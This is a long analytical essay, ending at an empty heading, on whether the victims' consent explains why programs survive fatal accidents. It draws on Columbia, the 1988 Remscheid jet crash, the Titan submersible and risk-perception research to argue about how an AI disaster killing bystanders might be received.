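# Deaths of volunteer professionals and deaths of bystanders: how far consent explains which fatal accidents programs survive

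## The claim and the kinds of victim

Spaceflight, submarine service and military aviation are mostly run by governments, and each has killed many of the people who work in it. The programs have generally continued afterwards. The consent explanation is that they survived because the victims were volunteer professionals who had accepted the risk. According to this explanation, the public could mourn them without turning against the work because they had chosen a dangerous job, trained for it and been paid for it. This matters for artificial intelligence because the people killed in an AI disaster may not have accepted the risk.

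Two accidents show the contrast. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning from orbit, and all seven astronauts aboard died. Debris fell on roads, fields and an office roof but injured no one on the ground. *A Look Ahead* (2003), from the official inquiry by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, supported a return to flight as soon as safety allowed. The shuttle flew again in 2005.

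On 8 December 1988 a US Air Force A-10, a ground-attack jet, crashed into an apartment building in the West German city of Remscheid. The Los Angeles Times reported in *6 Die as U.S. Jet Crashes on W. German Training Flight* that six people died, including the pilot, and 40 to 50 were injured. Later counts include one more resident among the dead. Two days after the crash, about 15,000 people marched against low-altitude training flights, according to the paper's column *The World* (1988). Within two years military aircraft over Germany generally had to stay above 1,000 feet.

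This pair of accidents can't show whether the two programs fared differently because of who died, since too much else differs. The jet belonged to a foreign air force training over a crowded country, and the Remscheid crash came at the end of a bad year. West Germany had seen 12 military air crashes since the end of March, and 70 people had died in August when Italian stunt planes collided at the Ramstein air show. Answering the question takes more cases and a way of sorting both the victims and the aftermaths.

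### Four classes of victim

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to intervene. He also sorted victims by their relation to the system that harms them.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | People who operate the system | An astronaut |
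| Second-party | Passengers, users and others involved who do not control it | An airline passenger |
| Third-party, or bystander | People with no part in the system | A villager under a falling rocket stage |
| Fourth-party | Fetuses and future generations | An unborn child whom radiation from a reactor accident harms |

These definitions do not mention consent. Perrow did think that, from operators to future generations, the number of people rises steeply, while they receive less compensation for the risk and know less about it. This makes the effect of consent hard to isolate. If a public reacts more angrily to the deaths of villagers than to those of astronauts, the villagers' numbers or their ignorance of the danger may matter as much as their lack of consent.

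The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course summary of the book, counts both the people at the controls and other workers on the site as first-party victims, but it also counts workers who exercise no control as second-party victims. Columbia's dead included a commander, a pilot and Ilan Ramon, whom the memorial page of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report lists as a payload specialist. Ramon could go in either class. The same page lists a man who took part in the search for debris, and he fits none of the four classes very well.

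Passengers have some choice about the risks they run, though the Ohio University summary notes that an unemployed person may take a risky job without feeling free to refuse it. Bystanders have very little choice. Airports and nuclear plants lie fairly close to every large American city, so it is hard to argue that bystanders could have lived elsewhere. Users of a system can also run risks they have never thought about. A slide on *normal accidents* by CAIDA, an Internet research group, applies Perrow's classes to the Internet and remarks that many people there aren't conscious of the risks they take. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that bystanders did not consent, but much less safe to assume that operators or users did.

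### Absorbed, restricted, ended

A program has "absorbed" a fatal accident if it resumes largely as before. The outcome is "restricted" if the program resumes under a ban or limit on some practice, and "ended" if it stops for good. The stand-down is the period after the accident when the program does not operate.

Columbia fits all three outcomes, depending on what one counts as the program and when one looks. Discovery flew on 26 July 2005 after a stand-down of about two and a half years, and an observer that summer might have classed the accident as "absorbed". But NASA had also tightened its rules, which counts as a restriction. Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2* describes a plan to send later missions only to the International Space Station, where astronauts would inspect the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles before docking. And in January 2004, before any shuttle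 had flown again, President George W. Bush had already announced that the shuttle would help finish the station and then retire in 2010 (The White House, 2004). The last flight came in 2011. American astronauts, meanwhile, kept travelling to the station on Russian spacecraft, so human spaceflight itself never ended.

It isn't clear that the deaths caused the retirement. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle program from 2005, later said that without the accident NASA would probably still be flying the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted the shuttle replaced "as soon as possible" because of the risks in its original design, its obsolete technology, and its age. The accident probably forced a review that the shuttle's condition would have justified anyway.

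Whether the program survived Remscheid depends just as much on when one looks. The United States, Britain and Canada suspended low-level jet training over West Germany until 2 January 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies Suspend Low-Level Flights* (1988). The flights resumed on schedule, and at that point the program seemed to have survived the accident, though opponents quoted by the Deseret News (1989) demanded a permanent end to the flights.

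The restrictions came later, in stages. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NATO Scales Back Maneuvers*, the West German defense minister prepared a plan in September 1989 that would cut the time a jet could spend at 250 feet from 28 minutes to 15. A general floor of 1,000 feet followed a year later and applied to every nation flying in Germany. The Earl of Arran, a UK defense minister, confirmed the floor in a UK Parliament debate on 21 February 1991. It was still in force in 1995, when a UK Parliament written answer of 18 May described it as the general rule for the Royal Air Force in Germany, with clearance down to 50 feet for limited periods in specific exercises.

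A useful verdict on whether a program survived has to specify what continued (the vehicle, the practice or the whole activity) and how long after the accident it is being judged. "The program survived" is true of both NATO flying in Germany and, for eight years, the shuttle, but it leaves out most of these details. The difference between restricting and ending an activity also matters to the public. In a poll that Stars and Stripes (1988) reported after Remscheid, 61 percent of West Germans thought low-level flights could be cut drastically without seriously threatening national security, but only 27 percent supported eliminating them.

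### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument from volunteer deaths to AI runs as follows.

1. The victims of the famous accidents had accepted the risk.
2. Publics and governments tolerate such deaths more than the deaths of bystanders.
3. This difference is why the programs continued.
4. The victims of an AI disaster would be bystanders.
5. So AI would be less protected after a disaster than those programs were.

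"Protected" here means unlikely to end because of an accident. It is not a judgment about whether a program deserves to continue.

Premise 1 concerns what the dead knew and whether they could have refused. Frank briefings would support it, as would cases of people who turned down an assignment without serious consequences. Evidence that crews were never told the odds would count against it, and there is some from the shuttle's early years. According to the Ohio University summary, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on a mission at about 1 in 100,000 or lower, while engineers and technicians closer to the hardware put it at about 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. An astronaut who trusted the managers' estimate would have accepted a risk at least 500 times smaller than the one the engineers saw.

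The best evidence for premise 2 would come from cases that differ only in who died, with the number of deaths and the purpose of the activity held fixed. Surveys can construct such cases, but they almost never occur in history. Some facts already count against the premise. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites a study in which falling aircraft debris killed an average of eight people a year in the United States between 1964 and 1999. Those people were clearly bystanders, and the country did not stop flying. Early polling on risk is ambiguous. Experts and members of the public rated thirty activities on traits that included voluntariness, and according to the Ohio University summary, the public's overall judgments were especially sensitive to uncertainty, catastrophe and effects on future generations. Voluntariness is missing from that list, although the items on it tend to accompany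 risks that nobody chose.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because people could tolerate volunteers' deaths more easily without that tolerance having saved any program. The ideal test would repeat the Columbia accident with bystanders among the dead. That was not so far from happening. A study for the Board estimated a 9 to 24 percent chance that the breakup would seriously injure at least one person on the ground. Over a city as dense as Houston, the most likely result was one or two casualties. Nobody can say what Congress would have done then. The practical substitute is to compare many accidents and see whether those that killed outsiders led to restriction or closure more often than similar accidents that killed only crews. The comparison has to include programs that closed after losing volunteers, because a list of only famous programs that survived can't show what saved them.

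The consent explanation also has rivals, two of them from Perrow's own work. He sorted technologies into those to abandon, those to restrict, and those to tolerate and improve. These groups resemble the three outcomes above, but they are recommendations, not records of what happened. He placed each technology by its potential for catastrophe and by how hard it would be to do without it. The second measure may explain a good deal. In 2003 the United States had a half-built space station and no other vehicle suited to finishing it, so the country might well have resumed flights no matter who had died.

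The other rival explanation is blame. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow observed that investigators generally blame operators first, and that if that blame is accepted, the system seems to need only new or better-trained operators. Crew deaths and operator blame often go together, so a program might continue after a crew's death because the inquiry faulted the crew, rather than because the crew had consented to the risk. Inquiry reports can help separate the two explanations because they record who or what was found at fault. The Columbia inquiry is a counterexample to the blame explanation because it faulted NASA's organization and culture.

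Premise 4 is a forecast. Realistic scenarios that harm people who had no involvement with the system would support it. Scenarios in which most of the dead are users, employees or soldiers would weaken it, because those people had some part in the system. Perrow's scheme would class a user as a second-party victim, and the CAIDA slide suggests that it is debatable whether using a product means accepting its dangers.

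The conclusion also assumes that other things are equal. If the shuttle continued mainly because the government had no substitute for it, an AI system on which a government depended just as heavily would be equally protected, even if its victims were bystanders. A record of programs losing support after bystander deaths, even when the state badly wanted to keep them, would support the conclusion.

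### Whether consent should matter, and whether it did

People easily confuse two questions about the deaths of volunteers and bystanders. The moral question is whether the two kinds of death should weigh differently when a society decides what to do with a dangerous technology. The causal question is whether they did weigh differently, and whether that changed what happened.

Perrow was mostly answering the moral question. When he estimated which systems could cause catastrophes, he left out operators and counted passenger deaths only when there were more than 100. The threat to bystanders and future generations was part of his case for abandoning nuclear power. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) says he held that hazardous systems with unborn victims should not be used. A 1985 review of the book in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law objected that his "catastrophic potential"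 was little more than a body count. The objection has some force, because if the number of deaths decides the matter, the victims' consent matters less morally than the four classes suggest.

None of this explains why any program continued. Perrow suggested a different and rather bleak cause. He observed that it is difficult to kill hundreds of people at once, and he thought this might be an important reason why elites keep building risky systems.

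The two questions also need different evidence, as premise 1 shows best. The moral question depends on whether the astronauts' consent was informed and free, while the causal question depends only on whether the public believed it was. A public convinced that the crew knew the odds may forgive the program even if managers had the odds badly wrong. The people who pay for the program must also accept its risks, and their acceptance is separate from that of the crew or the bystanders. After Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the White House, Congress and the American public had to acknowledge the dangers of spaceflight and be prepared to accept the consequences. They could agree or refuse, whatever the seven astronauts had agreed to.

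## What it means to have accepted a risk

Premise 1 is that the victims of the famous accidents had accepted the risk. Anyone who boards a spacecraft has accepted some risk, but perhaps not the one that kills them. Valid consent to a fatal risk has four conditions: the person must know roughly how likely the harm is, be free to refuse, have a tolerable alternative to agreeing, and die from the same risk they accepted. A diver who accepts the dangers of deep water hasn't accepted the risk of using an air tank that the hire shop knew was faulty.

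American astronauts seem largely free to refuse a mission. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014), a study of the ethics of long missions, NASA regularly updates astronauts on the risks, and they may decline a particular mission with little or no effect on their place on later ones. The study's source was Robert Behnken, an astronaut. His account describes the policy, and turning down a flight after years of training may be harder than the policy suggests.

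A worker can be free to refuse a risk without having a real alternative. A miner in a town with one employer can legally quit, but quitting may mean leaving town. This is one reason safety law doesn't always let workers decide for themselves. The Institute of Medicine notes that American employees may be unable to waive their legal protections. NASA follows the ordinary workplace rules for its staff on the ground but writes its own for spaceflight, so an astronaut can accept dangers that a technician at the same agency can't. In a case about benzene, the US Supreme Court treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death over a working lifetime as plainly unacceptable, while at least one astronaut would have accepted a 1 in 100 chance on a single flight.

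### The odds one astronaut would have taken

Rick Hauck flew on three shuttle missions in the 1980s and later ran a space insurance company. *Weighing the risks of human spaceflight*, in The Space Review, reports on a talk he gave in Washington in late May 2003, almost four months after the Columbia accident. By Hauck's count, 18 of the 430 people who had flown in space had died there, or just over four percent. If he had known of a four percent chance of death, he said, "I don't think I would have flown." At one percent, he thought he would have taken his chances.

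Hauck warned against reading the four percent as the odds for any one mission. It overstates them because many astronauts flew more than once. The shuttle had lost two of 113 flights, or about 1.8 percent, which falls between the risk Hauck would have taken and the risk he would have refused. The engineers' estimates that Feynman collected went no higher than one percent, so Hauck would probably have flown even if NASA had given him those instead of the managers' figure. That makes the managers' error look less important in his case, but being willing to accept a risk is different from having accepted it. People also have different limits. According to The Space Review, about four percent of the people climbing Mount Everest in the years before the talk had died, and climbers kept coming.

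Hauck accepted that taxpayers could vote on whether to fund NASA, but he objected to their voting on whether he risked his own life: "That is truly not an issue for the public to debate." He thought the crew should decide, once they were convinced that NASA had taken all reasonable measures to reduce the risk. The Space Review gives the public a somewhat larger role where a mission puts bystanders at risk. To protect bystanders, Hauck called for care in choosing orbits and reentry paths, though he doubted that any reentry could be harmless to people on the ground.

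### Pay, training, duty and heroism

Volunteer professionals get wages and training. Many have a duty to serve, and the public treats some of them as heroes. Any of these factors, which are distinct from consent, could make their deaths easier for a country to bear.

A wage shows that someone took a job, but it doesn't show that they knew the odds. Mountaineers usually accept great danger for no wage. Training is better evidence of knowledge, since people learn about hazards while learning to handle them. But it doesn't show that they volunteered, because armies also train conscripts.

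Duty is harder to separate from consent. The Institute of Medicine's examples of people whom society allows to run high risks start with firefighters, police officers and soldiers, who do so to defend other people or the nation. Most of them chose the work. But if the public accepts their deaths because of the work's purpose, it should also accept the death of a conscript doing the same work.

The public may react more strongly to a volunteer's death when it doesn't see the volunteer as a hero. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, died with six others aboard the shuttle Challenger in 1986. A Vice column argues that she is the only one of them most people can name, and that NASA would face a much harsher reaction if another teacher died than if a test pilot did. This is one writer's opinion, with no polling behind it. If the column is right, it weakens the consent explanation, because McAuliffe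 had agreed to fly just as the others had. The public would have been reacting to how ordinary she was, or perhaps to a suspicion that a teacher couldn't have understood the danger as well as a pilot.

### Accepting a hazard and excusing negligence

The idea behind premise 1 is also an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no legal wrong. Someone who knowingly and freely accepted a risk can't sue over the resulting harm. American lawyers usually call this defense assumption of risk.

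The defense that someone accepted a risk depends on which risk they accepted. A skier accepts steep slopes and patches of ice, but not a chairlift that the resort has failed to maintain. People who take up a dangerous activity normally still expect everyone else involved to take reasonable care. Negligence is a failure to take that care, so it adds a new risk to the ones they agreed to. The defense doesn't cover this added risk unless they knew about it and accepted it too.

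A signed waiver can go further, because the signer may also give up the right to sue over some kinds of carelessness. *Families who lost loved ones in the Titan sub tragedy* (Michael Casey, 2023) reports that some American states recognize these waivers and others don't. Courts have upheld waivers signed by scuba divers in Florida and skiers in Colorado. A court will also ask whether the signer understood the risks, whether the operator withheld information, and whether there was gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. These questions are close to the conditions for valid consent, so even a good waiver is only evidence that someone accepted a risk.

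### Crews, conscripts and soldiers under orders

The Challenger crew knew that their work was dangerous and were free to refuse it, but managers knew of a defect in the vehicle and didn't tell them. Nobody can brief a crew on every fault in a complex machine, so crews have to take a good deal on trust. Hauck's condition was that the agency had taken all reasonable measures. A crew that flies on that understanding has not accepted a serious defect that managers know about and have left unrepaired. A useful test is whether knowing about the defect would have changed a reasonable crew member's decision.

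A conscript, by contrast, may know the odds precisely and die from exactly the danger he expected, yet not have consented, because the law would have punished him for staying at home. Some conscripts would have volunteered anyway, but the state did not rely on their willingness when it drafted them.

A volunteer soldier whose officer orders him aboard an aircraft has only partly accepted the risk. He enlisted freely, but he isn't free to refuse the order. By enlisting, he agreed to let other people choose his risks later, within limits that nobody spelled out. That agreement seems to cover an ordinary transport flight. It is a much weaker justification for putting him on an aircraft that his commanders know is unsafe, or in an experiment that no recruit could have foreseen. Because he is a passenger, Perrow would count him as a second-party victim even though he is a professional.

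Premise 1 is therefore plausible for most volunteer professionals if it means only that they agreed to do something dangerous. If it means that they knew the odds and could still refuse when the time came, it is probably false for many of them.

### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fiber hull, imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. It belonged to OceanGate, a small company in Washington state. Courthouse News' *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight* (2025) names the dead as Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive; the French explorer Paul-Henri Nargeolet; the British adventurer Hamish Harding; and Shahzada Dawood and his son Suleman.

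OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", and most of them paid $250,000. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that this title misrepresented them and that they were paying passengers. Many did little or no scientific work, and some told investigators that nobody had checked whether they had completed the training in their contracts. The title helped OceanGate avoid the rules for small passenger vessels.

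On paper, few people have accepted a risk as explicitly as these customers did. The waiver they had to sign used the word "death" nine times, described the vessel as experimental, and stated that no regulator had certified it and that customers could decline to take part at any time.

The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that OceanGate timed the signing to put pressure on its customers. Customers discussed the terms in detail and signed only after they had paid and travelled to the point of departure, and those on the last voyage signed at sea, on the way to the wreck. Anyone who cancelled within 180 days of an expedition lost the whole payment. This pressure reduced the customers' freedom to refuse but did not remove it, since the trip was optional and losing even a very large payment is not like losing a livelihood.

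They knew much less about the odds. According to the waiver, the vessel had made fewer than 90 dives, 13 of them to the depth of the Titanic. But the hull then in use had made only 35 dives. OceanGate's count included dives made with an earlier hull, which it had retired after finding a large crack in 2019. When the company cancelled that year's expedition, it wrote to customers blaming a problem with the support ship and did not mention the crack.

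The second hull was probably damaged too. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that layers of the hull had likely separated at the end of dive 80, in 2022. The last dive was dive 88. OceanGate had never tested the hull well enough to know its real strength, and it misread its sensor data, so in the NTSB's view the company did not realize that it had to take the Titan out of service. The U.S. Coast Guard, however, believes Rush knew of anomalies in the data.

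If the NTSB is right, nobody knew the odds, so nobody could have told the passengers. People can still consent to an unmeasured risk, as long as they understand that no one has measured it. Early test pilots did this, and OceanGate in effect asked its customers to do the same by using the word "experimental". But Rush also claimed large safety margins and misled customers about the testing. A customer who believed him could easily have taken the nine mentions of death for legal boilerplate.

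Even Nargeolet, who had visited the wreck many times and whom OceanGate had designated a crew member, may not have known the risk he was taking. SBS's *Family of explorer who died in Titan sub disaster to sue* reports that his estate's lawyers allege the company purposely concealed many of the vessel's flaws from him. Rush comes closest to having accepted the risk that killed him, because he had been warned and nobody could order him to dive.

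In the days after the accident, Richard Daynard, a law professor, told Casey that it was a prime example of assumption of risk and that a court was unlikely to hold OceanGate liable unless the company had misrepresented the vessel's safety. Two years later, the Coast Guard's investigators found that Rush had misrepresented its safety and that his negligence had contributed to the deaths of the other four. If Rush had lived, they would have recommended that the Department of Justice consider a criminal case under the "seaman's manslaughter" law.

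The families can't use these findings as evidence in their civil suits, because federal law bars the use of such reports. Nargeolet's estate is seeking $50 million, and it and OceanGate were still arguing over documents in June 2026 (Adlin, *OceanGate Claims Explorer's Estate Withholding Critical Docs*, 2026). The following month, an insurer asked a federal court to rule that it need not pay to defend a wrongful death suit over the Titan, according to Mealey's *Insurer Disputes CGL, D&O Coverage For Suit Over Titan Implosion* (2026).

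OceanGate suspended operations in July 2023 and has since wound down. Its program ended even though everyone aboard had volunteered, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the consent explanation. OceanGate might well have closed whoever had died, because the accident killed the chief executive and destroyed the vessel, and the company was already so short of money that it had asked employees to go without pay for a while.

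One of the investigators' recommendations would limit the risks that passengers can consent to. It would require every American submersible that carries anyone other than its owner to meet recognized standards of construction and maintenance. Owners could still risk their own lives in uncertified vessels, but they could no longer take paying customers in them on the basis of a waiver.

### Imposing a risk on people who never agreed

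The residents of Remscheid had not consented to the risk. The standard objection to requiring consent from everyone put at risk is that this rule would forbid almost every activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of driving. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, so under a strict consent rule any resident could veto any driver. In their survey of the literature, the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis.

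Robert Nozick, who defends strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), didn't think it was credible to ban only those risks of a rights-violating harm whose probability exceeds some cutoff. People who believe in such rights hold that stealing even a pin violates them. If a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights however small it is, it is strange to insist on a minimum probability for a harm that is uncertain.

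Another solution is to permit the risk and require compensation. But money can't compensate the dead. And if people are owed compensation merely for being exposed to a risk, a driver owes something to everyone in town, which again makes ordinary activities like driving impractical.

Utilitarians avoid the problem by adding up the expected harms and benefits for everyone, but this gives consent no weight of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a utilitarian who goes by expected deaths has to choose to expose the one person. Many people would find that unfair, and the expected number of deaths is the same whether or not that person volunteered.

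In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tries to take each individual into account without giving everyone a veto. In Jussi Suikkanen's summary of Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right if one could justify it to others on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. Actual consent then matters less, so a resident who objects to all driving can be overruled if the objection is unreasonable.

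It is difficult to decide whether to judge people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a flying program gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of being killed. Beforehand, each person can complain only about a tiny risk, and the complaint is weak if the program brings them some real benefit. But the chance that at least one of them will die is about 63 percent, and afterwards anyone killed has the strongest possible complaint.

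*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma for contractualists. They can hardly justify the risks in most public policy if they count complaints after the event, but if they count only people's prospects beforehand, it is unclear how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Johann Frick defends the second option, known as *ex ante* contractualism, on which a risky policy must be justifiable to each person given their prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Endörfer objects that this gives no good basis for compensating the people who get hurt, although compensation is probably a large part of what makes dangerous but useful activities acceptable. Suikkanen would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under.

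Sven Ove Hansson's answer is the most useful for judging a real program. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but allows exceptions when people exchange risks and benefits fairly. A driver may endanger a neighbor because the neighbor may drive too. In a modern society the exchange can involve different kinds of risk and benefit, as long as the whole system is equitable and benefits the person exposed.

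Hansson's test gives a more interesting result for the low-level flights over West Germany than a strict consent rule, which would have grounded the jets from the start. The residents benefited from the flights because the pilots were training to defend them, but West Germans who lived far from any training route benefited too. Someone living under the jets could accept the need for military flying and still object that he was bearing more than his share of the danger.

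## Voluntary and imposed risk in research and safety rules

Premise 2 is that publics and governments tolerate the deaths of people who accepted a risk more than the deaths of bystanders. For this to be true, the death of a Remscheid resident has to reduce support for the program more than the pilot's death does, and the residents' sense of unfairness is not enough to show that. Before looking at more accidents, we can check whether people's general attitudes to risk show such a difference. Researchers have tried to measure it since the late 1960s, and regulators have had to set numerical limits on the danger a worker, a neighbor or a passenger may face.

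### Starr's ratio of 1,000 to 1

The most famous number comes from the engineer Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). Starr wanted a way for governments to judge how much risk from a new technology the public would accept. He looked at the risks people already tolerated instead of asking them. He assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms by trial and error. If so, the death rates of long-established activities show roughly how much risk the society accepts for their benefits. This method is called revealed preference because it infers what people want from what they do.

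For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure, so that a weekend of hunting could be compared with a year of using electricity. He estimated the yearly benefit to each person in dollars, using what people spent on voluntary activities and what involuntary activities were estimated to add to their income. He then plotted risk against benefit, with one line for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones.

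At the same level of benefit, the voluntary line was about 1,000 times higher. Starr concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. On both lines, the accepted risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit. If *R* is the risk, *B* is the benefit, and *a* and *b* are constants, then:

*R*(voluntary) = *aB*³

*R*(involuntary) = *bB*³

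Doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by eight in both cases. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *a*/*b*, which is about 1,000 whatever the benefit. So the ratio is a single number only if both lines have the same slope.

### The same data, fitted again

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) used Starr's data and method but had a computer find the best-fitting curves. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, rather than the third power Starr had found.

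The involuntary line had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit.

With these slopes, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is inversely proportional to *B* raised to the power 4.2 (6 minus 1.8) instead of constant, so each doubling of the benefit divides it by about 18. If voluntary risks are 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones at some level of benefit, they are about 54 times higher after one doubling and about three times higher after two. The lines cross before a third doubling, and beyond that point people appear to accept more risk when it is imposed on them. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio based on these data "speculative".

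Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves much either, because moving a single point can greatly change a curve fitted to three or four points. Starr had valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much of the economy depended on it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utilities industry instead and got at most about $100. They claimed that two reasonable methods could differ by a factor of ten, not that their own figure was right.

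The cube law had also relied on miners' wages, which seemed to rise with the danger of the work. But a miner would still earn a wage in a mine with no danger. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, roughly a coal miner's basic pay in 1967, to isolate the part of the wage that might compensate for danger. The remaining pay rose with risk in roughly a straight line. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones and have fewer accidents, so wages clearly reflected more than danger.

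Some of their objections apply to any study of this kind. People act on the risks they perceive, which a table of deaths can't show, and they have other motives too. Starr had observed that more people took up driving as it became safer, until its risk settled near the risk of dying from disease. He suggested that people might use disease as a yardstick for other risks. Otway and Cohen pointed out that real disposable income rose about fourfold while participation in driving rose about sevenfold, so perhaps more people drove because more could afford a car.

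The biggest problem for premise 2 is probably that Starr counted travel by car and airliner as involuntary. Most people who die in cars and airliners are drivers, passengers or crew, whom Perrow would class as first- or second-party victims. Even if the ratio of 1,000 were correct, it would mostly compare hunters and skiers with motorists and airline passengers, so it would be very weak evidence about astronauts and the people on the ground beneath them.

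Otway and Cohen rejected the number and the neat equations, but they still thought that having some control over the outcome, and being able to avoid the risk altogether, played an important part in whether people accepted it.

### Asking people what they accept

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, for which they asked people directly about risk, an approach Starr had avoided. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a small and politically engaged group. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, police work, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. Everyone then judged whether each activity's current risk was acceptable, should be lower or could be higher, and by how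 many times. Finally, they rated each activity on nine traits, including how voluntarily people took the risk.

The results fit poorly with Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) report in *What makes risk acceptable?* that the 1978 participants thought the activity should be safer in half of their judgments and found the existing risk acceptable in only 40 percent. An activity can evidently go on for decades at a level of risk that many people dislike. They may lack the power to change it, or they may not have thought about it until a researcher asked.

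How voluntary an activity was had almost no relationship with how risky it seemed, with a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread, which means fearing a danger at a gut level rather than having learned to live with it.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many overlapping ratings, and found two. One, later called "unknown risk", grouped hazards that seemed new, poorly understood, delayed and involuntary. The other, later called "dread risk", mostly reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal. But dread and the potential to kill many people at once were fairly strongly linked to both dimensions, so involuntary hazards also tended to be dreaded and catastrophic. In later studies by Slovic and colleagues, "involuntary" and "uncontrollable"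 both belonged to the dread dimension.

This overlap makes it hard to isolate the effect of consent. Someone may oppose a nuclear plant because nobody asked the neighbors, but the neighbors also have little control over the plant, and it could harm a great many people at once. Opinions about nuclear power alone can't show which of these matters most. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Paul Slovic argued that Starr had made too much of voluntariness, and that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also affect what people will accept.

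The Remscheid crash has the same problem. The residents had not agreed to the flights, but they also had no control over the jet, and they died at home. Any of these facts could have made their deaths more alarming than the pilot's.

### The survey repeated in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 survey online in August 2013, with the same 30 activities and almost the same questions. They recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Forty-two of the remaining 75 rated benefits and 33 rated risks. The sample was more varied than the Oregon group, but it also leaned Democratic.

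People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order in both surveys, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But they had become more comfortable with the risks. They judged the existing level acceptable about 66 percent of the time and thought the activity should be safer only about 26 percent of the time. Many of the activities had become safer since 1978.

Voluntariness was now strongly linked to dread. The table shows how strongly four traits were linked to each dimension. Values near 1 or −1 mean a strong link, and values near 0 mean almost none.

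| Trait | Unknown risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Voluntariness also helped predict how risky an activity seemed after Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other eight traits. Each step toward "involuntary" on a seven-point scale was associated with 10.2 more points of perceived risk. Average risk ratings ranged from 17 for food coloring to 77 for handguns. This is better evidence for premise 2 than anything in the 1978 survey.

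The finding is still rather fragile. In the same calculation, activities seem riskier when people have more control over them, the opposite of what one would expect. Voluntariness and control were also closely correlated (−0.80 between "involuntary" and "controllable"). With nine overlapping traits and only 30 activities, a calculation can easily attribute one trait's effect to another. Fox-Glassman and Weber also warn that both samples were too small for a quantitative comparison, so the shift since 1978 may partly reflect who took part.

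Premise 2 is about what people tolerate, and people can tolerate something that seems very risky. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured acceptable risk by dividing an activity's perceived risk by how many times safer people wanted it to be. Motor vehicles, for example, had a perceived risk of 50, and the people who had rated risks wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 6.3. The dread dimension predicted perceived risk well but did not significantly predict acceptable risk. The unknown dimension did predict acceptable risk, as people would accept less risk from activities whose dangers seemed less well understood. Since "involuntary" was about equally tied to both dimensions in 2013, this result doesn't settle whether voluntariness itself made a difference.

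Some individual answers fit premise 2 badly. Police officers are volunteer professionals, yet the people who had rated risks thought police work should be about 12 times safer. They thought pesticides, one of the most involuntary items on the list, could be slightly riskier than they were. These averages need some caution, because the same people also wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer, and a few extreme answers may have pulled the figure up. Still, there is no obvious sign that they dismissed danger to police officers because the officers chose the job.

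The ratings also suggest that Starr's two categories were too crude. On the scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), commercial aviation scored 2.88 and police work 2.84, so people rated flying on an airliner about as voluntary as being a police officer. Nuclear power scored highest, at only 5.08.

Neither survey asked how people would react to an accident. Someone who rates mountain climbing as voluntary might still demand new rules after an avalanche kills a party of climbers.

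### What an accident seems to predict

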